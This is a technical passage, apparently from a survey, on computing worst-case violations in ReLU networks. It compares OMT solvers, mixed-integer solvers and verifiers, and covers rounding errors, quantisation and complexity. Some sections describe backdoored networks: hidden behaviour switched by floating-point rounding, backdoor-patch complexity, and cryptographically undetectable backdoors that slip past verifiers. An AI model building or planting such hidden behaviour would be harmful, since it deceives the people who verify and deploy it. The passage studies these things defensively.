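L-BFGS came closest to the true maxima. Strong and colleagues found that the gradient methods often gave nearly the same values as the exact ones, but some gaps were substantial. They conclude that an approximate method may often be close enough if the user does not need a guarantee. However, the user cannot tell from the gradient result alone which queries have a large gap.

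Newer results for image classifiers are less favourable to simple gradient search. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tested projected gradient descent on 100 colour images, looking for the worst difference in scores between the right class and a wrong one. A value counted only if the search found a misclassified image, which it did for 42 images with a permitted change of 0.03 and for 21 with 0.01. Those values missed the true worst case by about 0.2 on average.

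Their own local search missed the maximum by 0.003 or less and returned a value for every image. It writes a neuron's total as p − q, where neither p nor q is negative and their product is 0, so p equals the neuron's output. The product equation is smooth and replaces the 0-or-1 variable, which lets a standard nonlinear solver handle the problem. The solver may stop at a local worst case, so this step alone doesn't prove that the value it finds is the maximum.

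### What a general OMT solver gives up and what it offers

An OMT solver calculates with exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators can become very long. Strong and colleagues mention reports that exact real arithmetic scales worse than floating-point arithmetic. A mixed-integer solver or network verifier rounds every number to a fixed length, which is much faster but introduces small errors.

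The other handicap is the plain encoding, which puts no limit on a neuron's output until the solver fixes its phase. A mixed-integer solver has the relaxation from the start, and a network verifier computes bounds layer by layer. The user can partly compensate by adding the relaxation to the OMT formula. For neuron 4, the inequality z ≤ 0.4·x is true for every input in the domain and limits z before the solver fixes the phase.

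Clause learning itself does not seem to be the obstacle. NeuralSAT, a network verifier, uses the same kind of conflict-driven search as an SMT solver but replaces the general arithmetic solver with one that computes bounds for networks. It came fourth of 13 tools in the main track of the 2026 verification competition and solved 2,637 of 3,373 queries. (The organisers also counted 94 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.)

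An OMT solver searches more slowly but accepts almost any logical structure. Suppose a lender requires monotonicity only for applicants who either have a guarantor or have both a long employment history and no missed payments. An OMT formula can express this condition with "and" and "or". In a mixed-integer program, each alternative needs its own 0-or-1 variable and valid constants, like l and u for a neuron. If a quantity has no known limits, there are no valid constants to use, but the OMT formula doesn't need any.

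OMT solvers can also handle strict inequalities. For example, if a rule applies only to salaries above 50,000 dollars, an OMT solver can exclude a salary of exactly 50,000. Mixed-integer solvers generally accept only "at most", "at least" and "equal to", within a small tolerance, so the user has to write something like "at least 50,000.01".

OMT can also handle more than linear arithmetic. For example, a lender's software might round the network's output down to whole dollars, store it as a fixed-width binary number and look up a cap by region. An OMT solver that supports the necessary theories can search for the largest violation in the whole system. This approach makes sense for a small network inside complicated software, but a mixed-integer solver or a dedicated verifier is the better choice for a large network with a simple rule.

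### The scale of exact methods in 2026

The best evidence on current verifiers comes from their annual competition, which has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* covers 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 queries in total.

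The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Like MarabouOpt, it splits on the phases of neurons and uses bounds to discard branches, but it rarely solves a linear program. Instead, it bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines and combines these lines through the layers to bound the final output. A graphics processor can do this for many branches at once. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 queries. Its developers built it in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

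Three tools solved all 186 queries about the aircraft networks within a limit of about two minutes per query. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and others never finished. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a query is. One set of 80 queries about the stability of a flying robot uses a network with only 275 parameters. The two best tools solved all 80, but no other tool solved more than nine. Networks trained to be easy to verify can also be difficult. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries within 1,000 seconds each.

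Tools in the competition report only that the rule holds, that it fails, or that they could not decide, and any valid counterexample earns full points, however small the violation. To find a maximum with such a tool, the user has to run it in a bisection loop, as Giraud and colleagues did for power grids. This has become much more practical. α,β-CROWN answered most of the competition's aircraft queries in less than three seconds, so 15 similar calls would take under a minute, though calls with a threshold close to the maximum could take far longer.

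Some recent tools aim for the maximum itself. The full method of Li and colleagues combines their local search with the bounds from α,β-CROWN's branch and bound. The local search finds an actual violation, the bounds give an upper limit on the worst possible violation, and the method stops when the size of the violation found is within a chosen distance ε of that limit. The method also prioritises neuron splits that agree with the phases at the worst input found so far.

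They report that this is 100 to 1,000 times faster than mixed-integer programming, depending on ε. That figure comes from a single difficult image, for which the mixed-integer solver needed more than 2,000 seconds. In a test on 100 images, they found a similar advantage for queries with more than about 120 unstable neurons. But that test timed only the local search, which finds a candidate for the worst case, while the mixed-integer solver also had to prove its answer. The full method limits the number of rounds, so it can end with a gap wider than ε.

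*GEAR* (2026) applies the verifiers' technique to optimisation problems outside neural networks. It divides the domain into boxes and uses a graphics processor to bound the objective on many of them at once. For the 16 boxes with the most promising bounds, it also solves linear programs on ordinary processors, then recalculates the resulting bounds rigorously.

The competition's closest match to the pair query is a new set of 50 monotonicity queries on the aircraft networks, which exists only in version 2.0 of the query language. Four tools found a counterexample for every query within the time limit, so none of the rules holds. The published results do not include the sizes of these violations.

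## Exact arithmetic, rounding errors and checkable answers

An OMT solver over linear arithmetic uses exact fractions, so if it reports a largest violation of 2, the true maximum over the real numbers is exactly 2. A mixed-integer solver's rounding and tolerances can make its answer slightly wrong, and occasionally badly wrong.

### What a tolerance can do

Suppose a mixed-integer solver accepts any phase variable within 0.00001 of a whole number, and a neuron's total can lie between −10,000 and 10,000. The value a = 0.00001 counts as 0, meaning inactive. But the constraint z ≤ u·a, with u = 10,000, still lets the neuron output 0.1 when it should output 0, and later weights can magnify this error. The solver may therefore report a violation that the network does not have. Running the network on the returned pair exposes such an error. An error is harder to notice when rounding makes the solver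 discard the branch that contains the true maximum.

Sebastiani and Tomasi compared OptiMathSAT with tools from GAMS, a commercial modelling system, which passed the problems to the mixed-integer solver CPLEX. These tools calculate in floating point and treat x > 0 as x ≥ 0.000001. Sebastiani and Tomasi checked OptiMathSAT's answers with another SMT solver, Yices, confirming that no solution had a lower objective value than the reported minimum and that some solution attained it. They adapted the check for minima that are approached but never reached. Every OptiMathSAT answer passed.

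The table compares OptiMathSAT's linear search with one of the best GAMS tools. The last three rows use the translation that gave GAMS the most correct answers. A wrong answer is either a wrong minimum or a false report that no solution exists. Most of the remaining runs timed out.

| Problems | Total | OptiMathSAT: correct | GAMS: correct | GAMS: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 600 | 568 | 432 | 0 |
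| Scheduling | 600 | 577 | 587 | 0 |
| Industrial formulas | 194 | 194 | 166 | 6 |
| Timed protocol | 392 | 385 | 14 | 14 |
| MaxSMT | 675 | 630 | 92 | 357 |

On one industrial formula, the GAMS tools returned a minimum of 0 where the correct answer was 2. After a change to two numerical settings, they reported that the formula had no solution. Sebastiani and Tomasi conjecture that floating-point arithmetic and the treatment of strict inequalities caused at least some of these problems. The GAMS tools also handled complicated logical structure poorly, so rounding may explain only some of the errors. On the packing and scheduling problems, which came from the GAMS tools' own field, the answers differed by at most about 0.00001. The error rates in the last two rows are therefore weak evidence of how accurate these tools would be on a ReLU network written directly as a mixed-integer program.

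Network verifiers make such mistakes too. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites earlier reports of occasional wrong results from both MIPVerify and Reluplex. Reluplex is an SMT solver, but it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so not every SMT solver guarantees an exact answer.

### Certifying the maximum

A certificate that the example network's maximum violation is 2 consists of the pair (3, 4), which attains this violation, and a proof that adding v > 2 to the formula makes it unsatisfiable.

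For a single phase pattern, such a proof is a short list of multipliers. If x lies between 2 and 3 and x′ between 3 and 4, the violation is v = 3x + 2x′ − 15, and the proof is:

```
3 times  x ≤ 3    gives  3x ≤ 9
2 times  x′ ≤ 4   gives  2x′ ≤ 8
added together:   3x + 2x′ ≤ 17,  so  v ≤ 2
```

Such multipliers exist for every set of linear inequalities that has no solution. The full proof contains a list of multipliers for each conflict the arithmetic solver found, and the logical steps showing that the learned clauses rule out every phase pattern. A small program can check the proof, so the user needs to trust only that program and the formula. The proof can be very long because it has to cover everything the search ruled out.

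Rounded multipliers can still prove a slightly weaker bound. If a floating-point solver returns 2.9999999 instead of 3, the sum leaves 0.0000001·x unaccounted for. Since x is at most 5 throughout the domain, the remainder is at most 0.0000005, so we can still prove v ≤ 2.0000002. Conservative mixed-integer solvers similarly round in the safe direction. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact mixed-integer solving, which they expect to be too slow for neural networks.

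The SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 can output proofs of unsatisfiability. A user can therefore take the maximum from any optimiser, here 2, add v > 2 to the formula, and ask one of these solvers to prove that the result is unsatisfiable. The network verifier Marabou can produce proofs with multipliers like those above, and the mixed-integer solver SCIP has an exact mode that writes certificates. Tools in the annual verification competition report that a rule holds without submitting a proof.

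### The network that actually runs

Even a checked proof describes the network over the real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating point. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. As a result, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. The order also matters, since 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Different processors and software libraries add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

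Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find mistakes in networks that MIPVerify had declared robust. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the permitted input where the right class had its smallest lead, and made tiny random changes to that input. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same calculation and found a misclassified input in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of these. The largest lead that the changes reversed was 0.00032.

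Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, obtained similar results starting from unmodified images of handwritten digits. They moved each image in tiny steps until the network's prediction changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the distance moved. A correct verifier should certify none of these radii. A verifier based on the mixed-integer solver Gurobi certified 1,531 of 9,671, or 15.8%, for an ordinarily trained network. β-CROWN certified 2.6% for a much smaller network.

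These rates apply only to radii very close to the largest one for which the property holds, so they don't mean that one certificate in six is wrong. In these experiments, rounding reversed a verdict only where the margin was almost zero. A lender can usually ignore an error this small after finding a fall of 20,000 dollars, but not when checking whether the loan ever falls at all, because a monotonic network may have long flat stretches where the smallest rounding error produces a fall.

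Certifying a slightly larger radius than necessary makes such failures less likely but does not rule them out. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large inputs for which the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000.

An attacker can also design a network so that rounding changes its behaviour. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a neuron to a digit classifier that computes a sum like 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, and the result switches a hidden behaviour on or off. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's behaviour depended on the order of addition. On the same graphics processor and with the same software, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

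Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All missed the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest version of the behaviour that depended on order. An exact OMT solver would not help, because over the real numbers the sum is always 1 and the harmful behaviour never appears.

If the deployed output always lies within r of the exact output, and M is the exact maximum violation, then no pair of outputs from the deployed network has a violation above M + 2r, because each output can be off by up to r. Interval arithmetic can supply r if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. However, Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is guaranteed to cover the deployed result only if it adds the numbers in a suitable order, such as the one the deployed network uses. On a graphics processor, the deployed network's order may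 change from run to run.

Rounding can also stop the monotone envelope from being monotone. At input 3.5 of the example network, the solver returns the exact output at input 3, which is 3. Input 3 needs no correction, so its output comes from the deployed software. If the software computes 3.0000002 there, the corrected output falls by 0.0000002 between the two inputs. Using the solver's exact value at every input avoids this, because rounding exact values to the nearest machine number never reverses their order.

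Jia and Rinard suggest designing the network so that the discrepancy can be removed. If all activations are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together. As long as the implementation's error is less than half that combined step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value on any machine.

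### Optimising over the machine's own numbers

A quantised network stores each number in a few bits, often eight, to save memory and computation. If four of the eight bits hold the fraction, the network can represent numbers from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. Some hardware wraps around when a result is too large, so adding 1/16 to 7.9375 gives −8. A network that is monotonic over the real numbers could then violate monotonicity by almost 16.

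The theory of bit-vectors describes this arithmetic exactly, including rounding and overflow. An OMT solver for bit-vectors can find the maximum by fixing one bit of the violation at a time, starting with the most valuable. Suppose the example network works in quarters and v is a four-bit number of quarters, restricted to values of zero or more. The solver asks:

```
can the bit worth 8 be 1?    yes, so v is at least 8
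can the bit worth 4 be 1?    no, v cannot reach 12
can the bit worth 2 be 1?    no, v cannot reach 10
can the bit worth 1 be 1?    no, v cannot reach 9
```

The maximum is 8 quarters, or 2. Bisection over the real numbers never reached this value exactly, but here v has only 16 possible values, so four questions are enough. *Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* describes this algorithm, which Nadel and Ryvchin proposed, and adds a parallel version. Each bit of an objective depends on the bits before it, but separate objectives can be optimised at the same time. On eight processor cores, the parallel version was on average 7.4 times as fast as Z3's optimiser and 5.4 times as fast as OptiMathSAT. The test problems came from analysing compiled programs, not neural networks.

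In *Optimization Modulo the Theories of Signed Bit-Vectors and Floating-Point Numbers*, Trentin and Sebastiani (2019) extended the method to floating-point numbers and built it into OptiMathSAT. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and further digits. The solver fixes the sign first, because the sign determines which exponent is best. To maximise v, it looks for the largest exponent if v can be positive, but the smallest if v can only be negative. The procedure needs at most n + 2 solver calls for a number with n bits, so at most 34 for the 32-bit format.

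Few solver calls are needed, but each can be hard. Solvers usually translate every addition and multiplication into a circuit of logic gates, so linear programming can no longer maximise v over a whole phase pattern at once. The formula also fixes one order of addition, so its answer applies only to machines that add in the same order.

### What finite arithmetic does to the complexity

Verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a counterexample. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantised networks against rules about individual bits is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however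 long it takes, and researchers generally believe it is larger than NP.

This seemed to show that quantisation makes verification harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, trace the difference to the rules instead:

| Network | Linear rules | Rules about individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
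| Exact weights, fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

For monotonicity, checking whether a violation exceeds a given threshold needs only linear rules, so the problem remains NP-complete. The complexity rises to PSPACE only if the property includes a rule about individual bits and the problem gives the bit width as a number. Writing the width 1,000,000 takes seven digits, but an input of that width has a million bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem itself and too long to write down and check quickly.

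For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues show that a reasonable amount of memory is still enough. Their procedure reads all the numbers one bit position at a time and stores only the carries, the rounding and the phase pattern. The same approach works for floating-point numbers if the exponent has a constant width. If the exponent can be arbitrarily wide, adding a large number to a small one may require shifting the small one by an enormous number of places, and storing the bits in between can take exponential memory. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether a better procedure exists for that case.

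## Why the maximum is computable but hard to compute

Finding a ReLU network's largest violation of a linear rule is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes with the correct answer. A problem is tractable if some algorithm also does this in a reasonable time, usually one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Finding the largest violation is not tractable for all networks unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

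### Why an algorithm always finishes

Take a network with n ReLU neurons, counting both copies in a pair query, and rational weights. Suppose that the rule and the domain use only "at most", "at least" and "equal to", and that both phases of each neuron include the point where its total is zero. The proof has four steps:

1. There are at most 2ⁿ phase patterns, and every input fits at least one of them.
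2. Within one pattern, all the constraints are linear and so is the violation v. Maximising v is therefore a linear program.
3. An algorithm such as simplex solves each linear program in finitely many steps. It either finds that no input fits the pattern, or that v has no upper limit, or it returns an input where v is largest.
4. The largest of these values is the maximum violation, because the patterns together cover every input and describe the network exactly.

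If the rule contains "or", the algorithm tries each alternative separately, which adds more linear programs but still finitely many.

For the pair query on the example network, this means solving 256 linear programs. Of these, 237 have no solution, and 15 are the combinations from the earlier table. The other four each allow only a single pair, with x = x′ at a crease and a violation of 0. Four of the 15 programs from the table give the maximum of 2, all at the pair (3, 4).

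The proof also covers unbounded domains. A linear program with a finite best value always reaches it, so the maximum violation is either reached or infinite. If x can be any number from 0 upwards, the largest fall in the example network's output is still 2, because the output keeps rising after 4. Without neuron 5, the output would fall by 2 for every unit of x beyond 3, and the largest fall would be infinite. If the domain has a strict bound, such as x > 3, the violation can approach a finite limit without reaching it, because the domain can exclude the worst input.

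The maximum is also the optimal value of a linear program with rational coefficients, so it is a fraction whose number of digits the user can bound in advance. This lets bisection find it exactly. In the example network, all creases are at whole numbers and all slopes are whole numbers, so the largest fall is a whole number. After two calls, bisection had narrowed it to between 1.5 and 2.25, so it must be 2. In general, two different fractions with denominators up to D are at least 1/D² apart, so a range narrower than that contains only one candidate. The number of calls grows polynomially with the length of the network's description, so most of the difficulty must be in answering the yes-or-no question.

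### Finding a counterexample and ruling one out

Wurm (2025) shows in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the search for a counterexample is in NP. A short proof that a counterexample exists lists the phase of every neuron and which of the rule's inequalities hold, but not the counterexample itself. The checker then solves one system of linear inequalities to confirm that some input fits the list.

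Because the search is NP-complete, a fast algorithm for every ReLU network would give fast algorithms for all other problems in NP, including scheduling and packing. The reverse question, whether the rule holds for every input, is co-NP-complete. Papers use either label, depending on which question they address.

A counterexample always has a short proof, but unless NP = co-NP, some networks that obey their rule have no short proof of it in any format. So in a certificate for the maximum violation, only the proof that no pair exceeds that maximum can become unmanageably long.

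Small, shallow networks do not avoid the problem. Earlier hardness proofs needed either more outputs than inputs or an unlimited number of layers. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that one hidden layer and one output are enough. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights, and ask whether its points can form two groups such that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete. Their network has one input per point, and each edge between points i and j contributes

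weight × (ReLU(x[i] − x[j]) + ReLU(x[j] − x[i]))

The bracket equals the distance between the two inputs. If the inputs are 1 for the points in one group and 0 for the rest, the output is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. Froese and colleagues prove that the output can be positive only if some way of splitting the points into two groups makes this total positive.

All the creases of this network pass through the point where every input is zero. Moving an input towards that point shrinks the output but never changes its sign, so the question is just as hard on a tiny domain around the point. Narrowing the domain usually makes verification easier because many neurons become stable, but in this network no neuron becomes stable, however small the domain around that point.

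A single output is also enough to express any rule that combines linear inequalities with "and" and "or". Isac and colleagues prove that one can convert the network and such a rule into a new network with one output, whose largest value determines whether a counterexample exists. They cite an earlier proof that this question remains NP-complete even if the answer may be off by a small amount.

### How the wording of a question limits its difficulty

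Wurm's 2026 paper derives results of this kind from a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem concerns statements in linear arithmetic that begin with quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for all" and "there is". Its result depends on how often the two kinds alternate. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind form one block, so "for all x and for all x′" has one block and "there is an x such that for all x′" has two.

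Sontag's theorem places a statement with k blocks at level k of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems. NP and co-NP form the first level. Most researchers believe that every level contains problems harder than those below it.

| Question | Blocks | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does some pair of inputs break monotonicity? | there is | 1 (NP) |
| Does every pair obey monotonicity? | for all | 1 (co-NP) |
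| Is there a patch that gives every image carrying it the same chosen label? | there is, for all | 2 |
| Does every input have a small change that flips its label? | for all, there is | 2 |

A network's formula has a variable for every neuron, and each one also needs a quantifier. These quantifiers add no blocks, because the input determines every neuron's value, so the neuron variables can join the input's block. The level therefore depends only on the quantifiers in the question.

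The theorem gives an upper bound on how hard a question can be, but proving that a question is that hard requires a separate construction. Wurm provides one for the third row, which describes a hidden backdoor in an image classifier, when the patch's pixel values come from a finite set. Whether the fourth row's question also reaches the bound is still an open problem.

The first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ in how many calls to a yes-or-no verifier a user needs. Polynomially many calls are enough to find the largest violation, but Wurm proves that they are not enough for backdoors unless the hierarchy collapses to a lower level.

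The theorem applies only when the question can be written in linear arithmetic and the quantifiers range over inputs, so it does not cover smooth activations or uncertain weights. Rules about individual bits can also be harder, as the PSPACE results for quantised networks show.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Sontag's theorem shows that checking monotonicity is in co-NP. To show that it is co-NP-complete, Wurm builds a network from a logical formula in which every clause joins three literals with "or". Here is an example with two clauses:

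```
clause 1:  p or q or r
clause 2:  not p or not q or r
```

The network has one input for each of p, q and r, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Since the inputs can be any real numbers, the network first turns each literal into a value between 0 and 1:

```
value of p      =  2·ReLU(p − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(p − 1)
value of not p  =  2·ReLU(0.5 − p) − 2·ReLU(−p)
```

The value of p is 0 up to p = 0.5, rises to 1 at p = 1 and then stays there. The value of "not p" does the same in the other direction, so at most one of the two is positive. Each clause then adds its three literal values to get a sum s, and cuts the result off at 1:

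```
clause  =  ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)
```

The output is the sum of the clauses. These are some of its values:

| p, q, r | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For inputs of 0 and 1, the output is the number of true clauses. Rounding any other inputs to 0s and 1s (with 0.5 rounding down) never lowers the output. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its inputs was either exactly 0.5 or on the side of 0.5 that makes its literal false. All three literal values were then already 0, so the clause contributed 0. Every other clause contributed at most 1 before rounding and contributes exactly 1 afterwards.

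The network's maximum output is therefore the largest number of clauses that can be true together, which is 2 here. If the clauses were "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p", it would be 1. Finding this number for a given formula is the MAX-3-SAT problem, so an algorithm that computes the exact maximum of every ReLU network also solves MAX-3-SAT.

To turn this into a question about monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and two more neurons. With m clauses, they compute:

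```
g       =  ReLU(count − (m − 1))
output  =  ReLU(g − t)
```

If all the clauses can be true together, some input gives g = 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. Otherwise, g is always 0 and the output is constant. The network is therefore monotonic in t exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

### Why estimates can be hard too

Wurm uses this network only for the yes-or-no question, but it also rules out a fast algorithm for estimating the largest violation. The output always lies between 0 and 1, and its largest fall is either 0 or 1, so an estimate with an error of less than 0.5 would determine whether the formula can be true.

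*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for the largest output of a network. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the maximum, because even an estimate a million times too small would still show whether the maximum is positive or 0.

With 1,000 clauses, the neuron g responds only to whether the count reaches 1,000 or stops at 999, so slightly inaccurate weights could blur the difference. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests whether noise in the weights removes the hardness. Its proof uses a network with one hidden layer and four neurons per clause. The network's maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

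Soltanalian combines this network with Johan Håstad's 2001 theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most nine-tenths can be. With 6,000 clauses, the maximum output is 2,000 in the first case and at most 1,800 in the second. So an algorithm that always found an input with more than 90% of the maximum output could be used to distinguish the two cases.

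If each clause has three different variables, setting the variables to 0 or 1 at random makes seven-eighths of the clauses true on average. For these networks, random guessing therefore achieves at least seven-eighths of the maximum on average. By Håstad's theorem, no fast algorithm can guarantee any larger fraction unless P = NP.

The gap between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and so does the total effect of noise in the weights. If the noise is small enough, the gap very likely stays larger than that effect. Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and bias, which are originally between −1 and 1. For a formula with at least 64 clauses, the noise has less than a 0.04% chance of changing the verdict. So no exact verifier has a polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every network, unless all problems in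 NP have fast randomised algorithms.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Individual linear programs have been solvable in polynomial time since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in the 1970s, so they are not what makes the maximum hard to compute. With the earlier polynomial-time algorithms, the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the coefficients. In November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

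The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved. As a result, a simplex method that only moves along edges from one exact corner to the next cannot always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real implementations also use other techniques, such as slightly shifting the constraints. She and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

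The maximum is hard to compute because of the number of linear programs. Many phase patterns fit no input, and the number that remain depends heavily on how many inputs the network has. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) phase patterns but at most 5,051 linear pieces, because 100 straight lines cannot divide a plane into more regions than that. With ten inputs, the limit is about 19 trillion pieces.

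Froese and colleagues use this to compute the maximum without trying every pattern. Their algorithm divides the domain along the creases of the first layer, then divides each region along the creases of the second layer, and so on. It then solves one linear program per region. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons per layer, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power (ℓ − 1)·d. The running time is therefore polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed.

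Both numbers appear in the exponent, and Froese and colleagues give evidence that this is unavoidable. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can remove the number of inputs from the exponent of n, even for one hidden layer. Depth causes the same difficulty, since deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard even with a single input if the network may have any number of layers.

Froese and colleagues also described their algorithm as essentially optimal, but that conclusion relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which is now known to be false. The hypothesis stated that, for some positive constant c, every algorithm for deciding whether a formula with n variables and three literals per clause is satisfiable takes at least 2^(c·n) time. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI published a faster algorithm in October 2026, and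 Anthropic followed with its own paper. A simpler refutation appeared a month later, and Cook (2026) describes it in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The NP-completeness results still hold because they do not depend on this hypothesis. The refutation has no effect on today's solvers either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

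### What worst-case results mean for a trained network

NP-completeness describes how the difficulty grows over an infinite family of networks, including the hardest ones, so it does not determine how long a solver needs for one particular network. The clause-counting networks are hard because somebody chose their weights to encode a hard formula. Training sets weights to fit data, and these proofs give no reason to think that it produces such encodings. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

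Exact methods have succeeded on some networks with millions of parameters and run out of time on others with only a few hundred ReLUs. The number of neurons that can change phase and the looseness of the relaxation are better predictors of whether an exact method will finish than the complexity class is. The most reliable test is to run a solver on the network.

The worst case does matter if the network's supplier has something to hide. A developer could build a clause-counting network from a formula that is true only if its variables encode a cipher's secret key. The developer would know an input at which the output falls by its full range, but anyone else would have to break the cipher to find it. Wurm cites a stronger result by Goldwasser and colleagues, who show how to plant a backdoor that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect. A lender who buys a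 network from an untrusted supplier therefore cannot treat a solver's timeout even as weak evidence that the network is safe.

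## Where decidability becomes uncertain or fails

For a ReLU network and a linear property, some algorithm always finds the largest violation. That guarantee comes from linear arithmetic, but a user can unintentionally introduce constraints outside it, for example by using Euclidean distance or smooth activation functions.

| Addition to the query | Where it comes from | Can an algorithm always decide the query? |
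|---|---|---|
| Products of real variables | Euclidean distance, uncertain weights | yes |
| Products of whole numbers without limits | counts multiplied together | no |
| The exponential function | sigmoid and tanh neurons | unknown |
| The exponential function, limited inputs, a small tolerance | the same neurons | yes |
| Input sequences of any length | recurrent networks | no |

### Products of real variables

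Suppose a network computes x + y, and the inputs may move by a Euclidean distance of at most 1 from the point where both are 0:

```
x² + y² ≤ 1
maximise x + y
```

The maximum is √2, about 1.414. It is not a fraction, so a solver for linear arithmetic has no way to return it.

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers. The key step eliminates quantified variables. For example, "there are x and y with x² + y² ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ t" is equivalent to "t ≤ 0 or t² ≤ 2", which contains only t. The largest t that satisfies this condition is the maximum of x + y, and a solver can store it exactly as the root of t² = 2 between 1 and 2.

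The drawback is the running time. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the running time of Tarski's own algorithm, and later algorithms need doubly exponential time. The doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) already has a 309-digit value at n = 10. Deciding only whether satisfying values exist is easier, and John Canny proved in 1988 that it can be done with polynomial memory.

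A solver can handle a single Euclidean distance without any of this. To check whether x + y can reach 1.4, it can find the closest point to the origin where x + y = 1.4, which is (0.7, 0.7). The squared distance is 0.98, which is below 1, so x + y can reach 1.4. It can't reach 1.5, because the squared distance would be 1.125. For a fixed phase pattern, the smallest squared distance is always a rational number, and algorithms can find it in polynomial time.

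Maximising a Euclidean distance is harder, but Wurm shows that it stays in the same complexity class as linear rules. His example is the privacy question of whether all inputs that produce a given range of outputs lie close together. If they do, the output reveals approximately what the input was. Within one pair of phase patterns, the largest distance occurs at a corner of the permitted region, if the region is bounded. The corner's coordinates are fractions of reasonable length, so the corner is a short proof that two inputs are far apart. Finding the right corner can take exponential time even when all the phases are known, whereas a linear objective needs only one linear program.

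### Products of whole numbers

Whole-number inputs don't make a query undecidable as long as the query only adds them and multiplies them by constants. The lecture notes list two decidable theories of this kind, one for whole numbers alone and one for whole and real numbers together.

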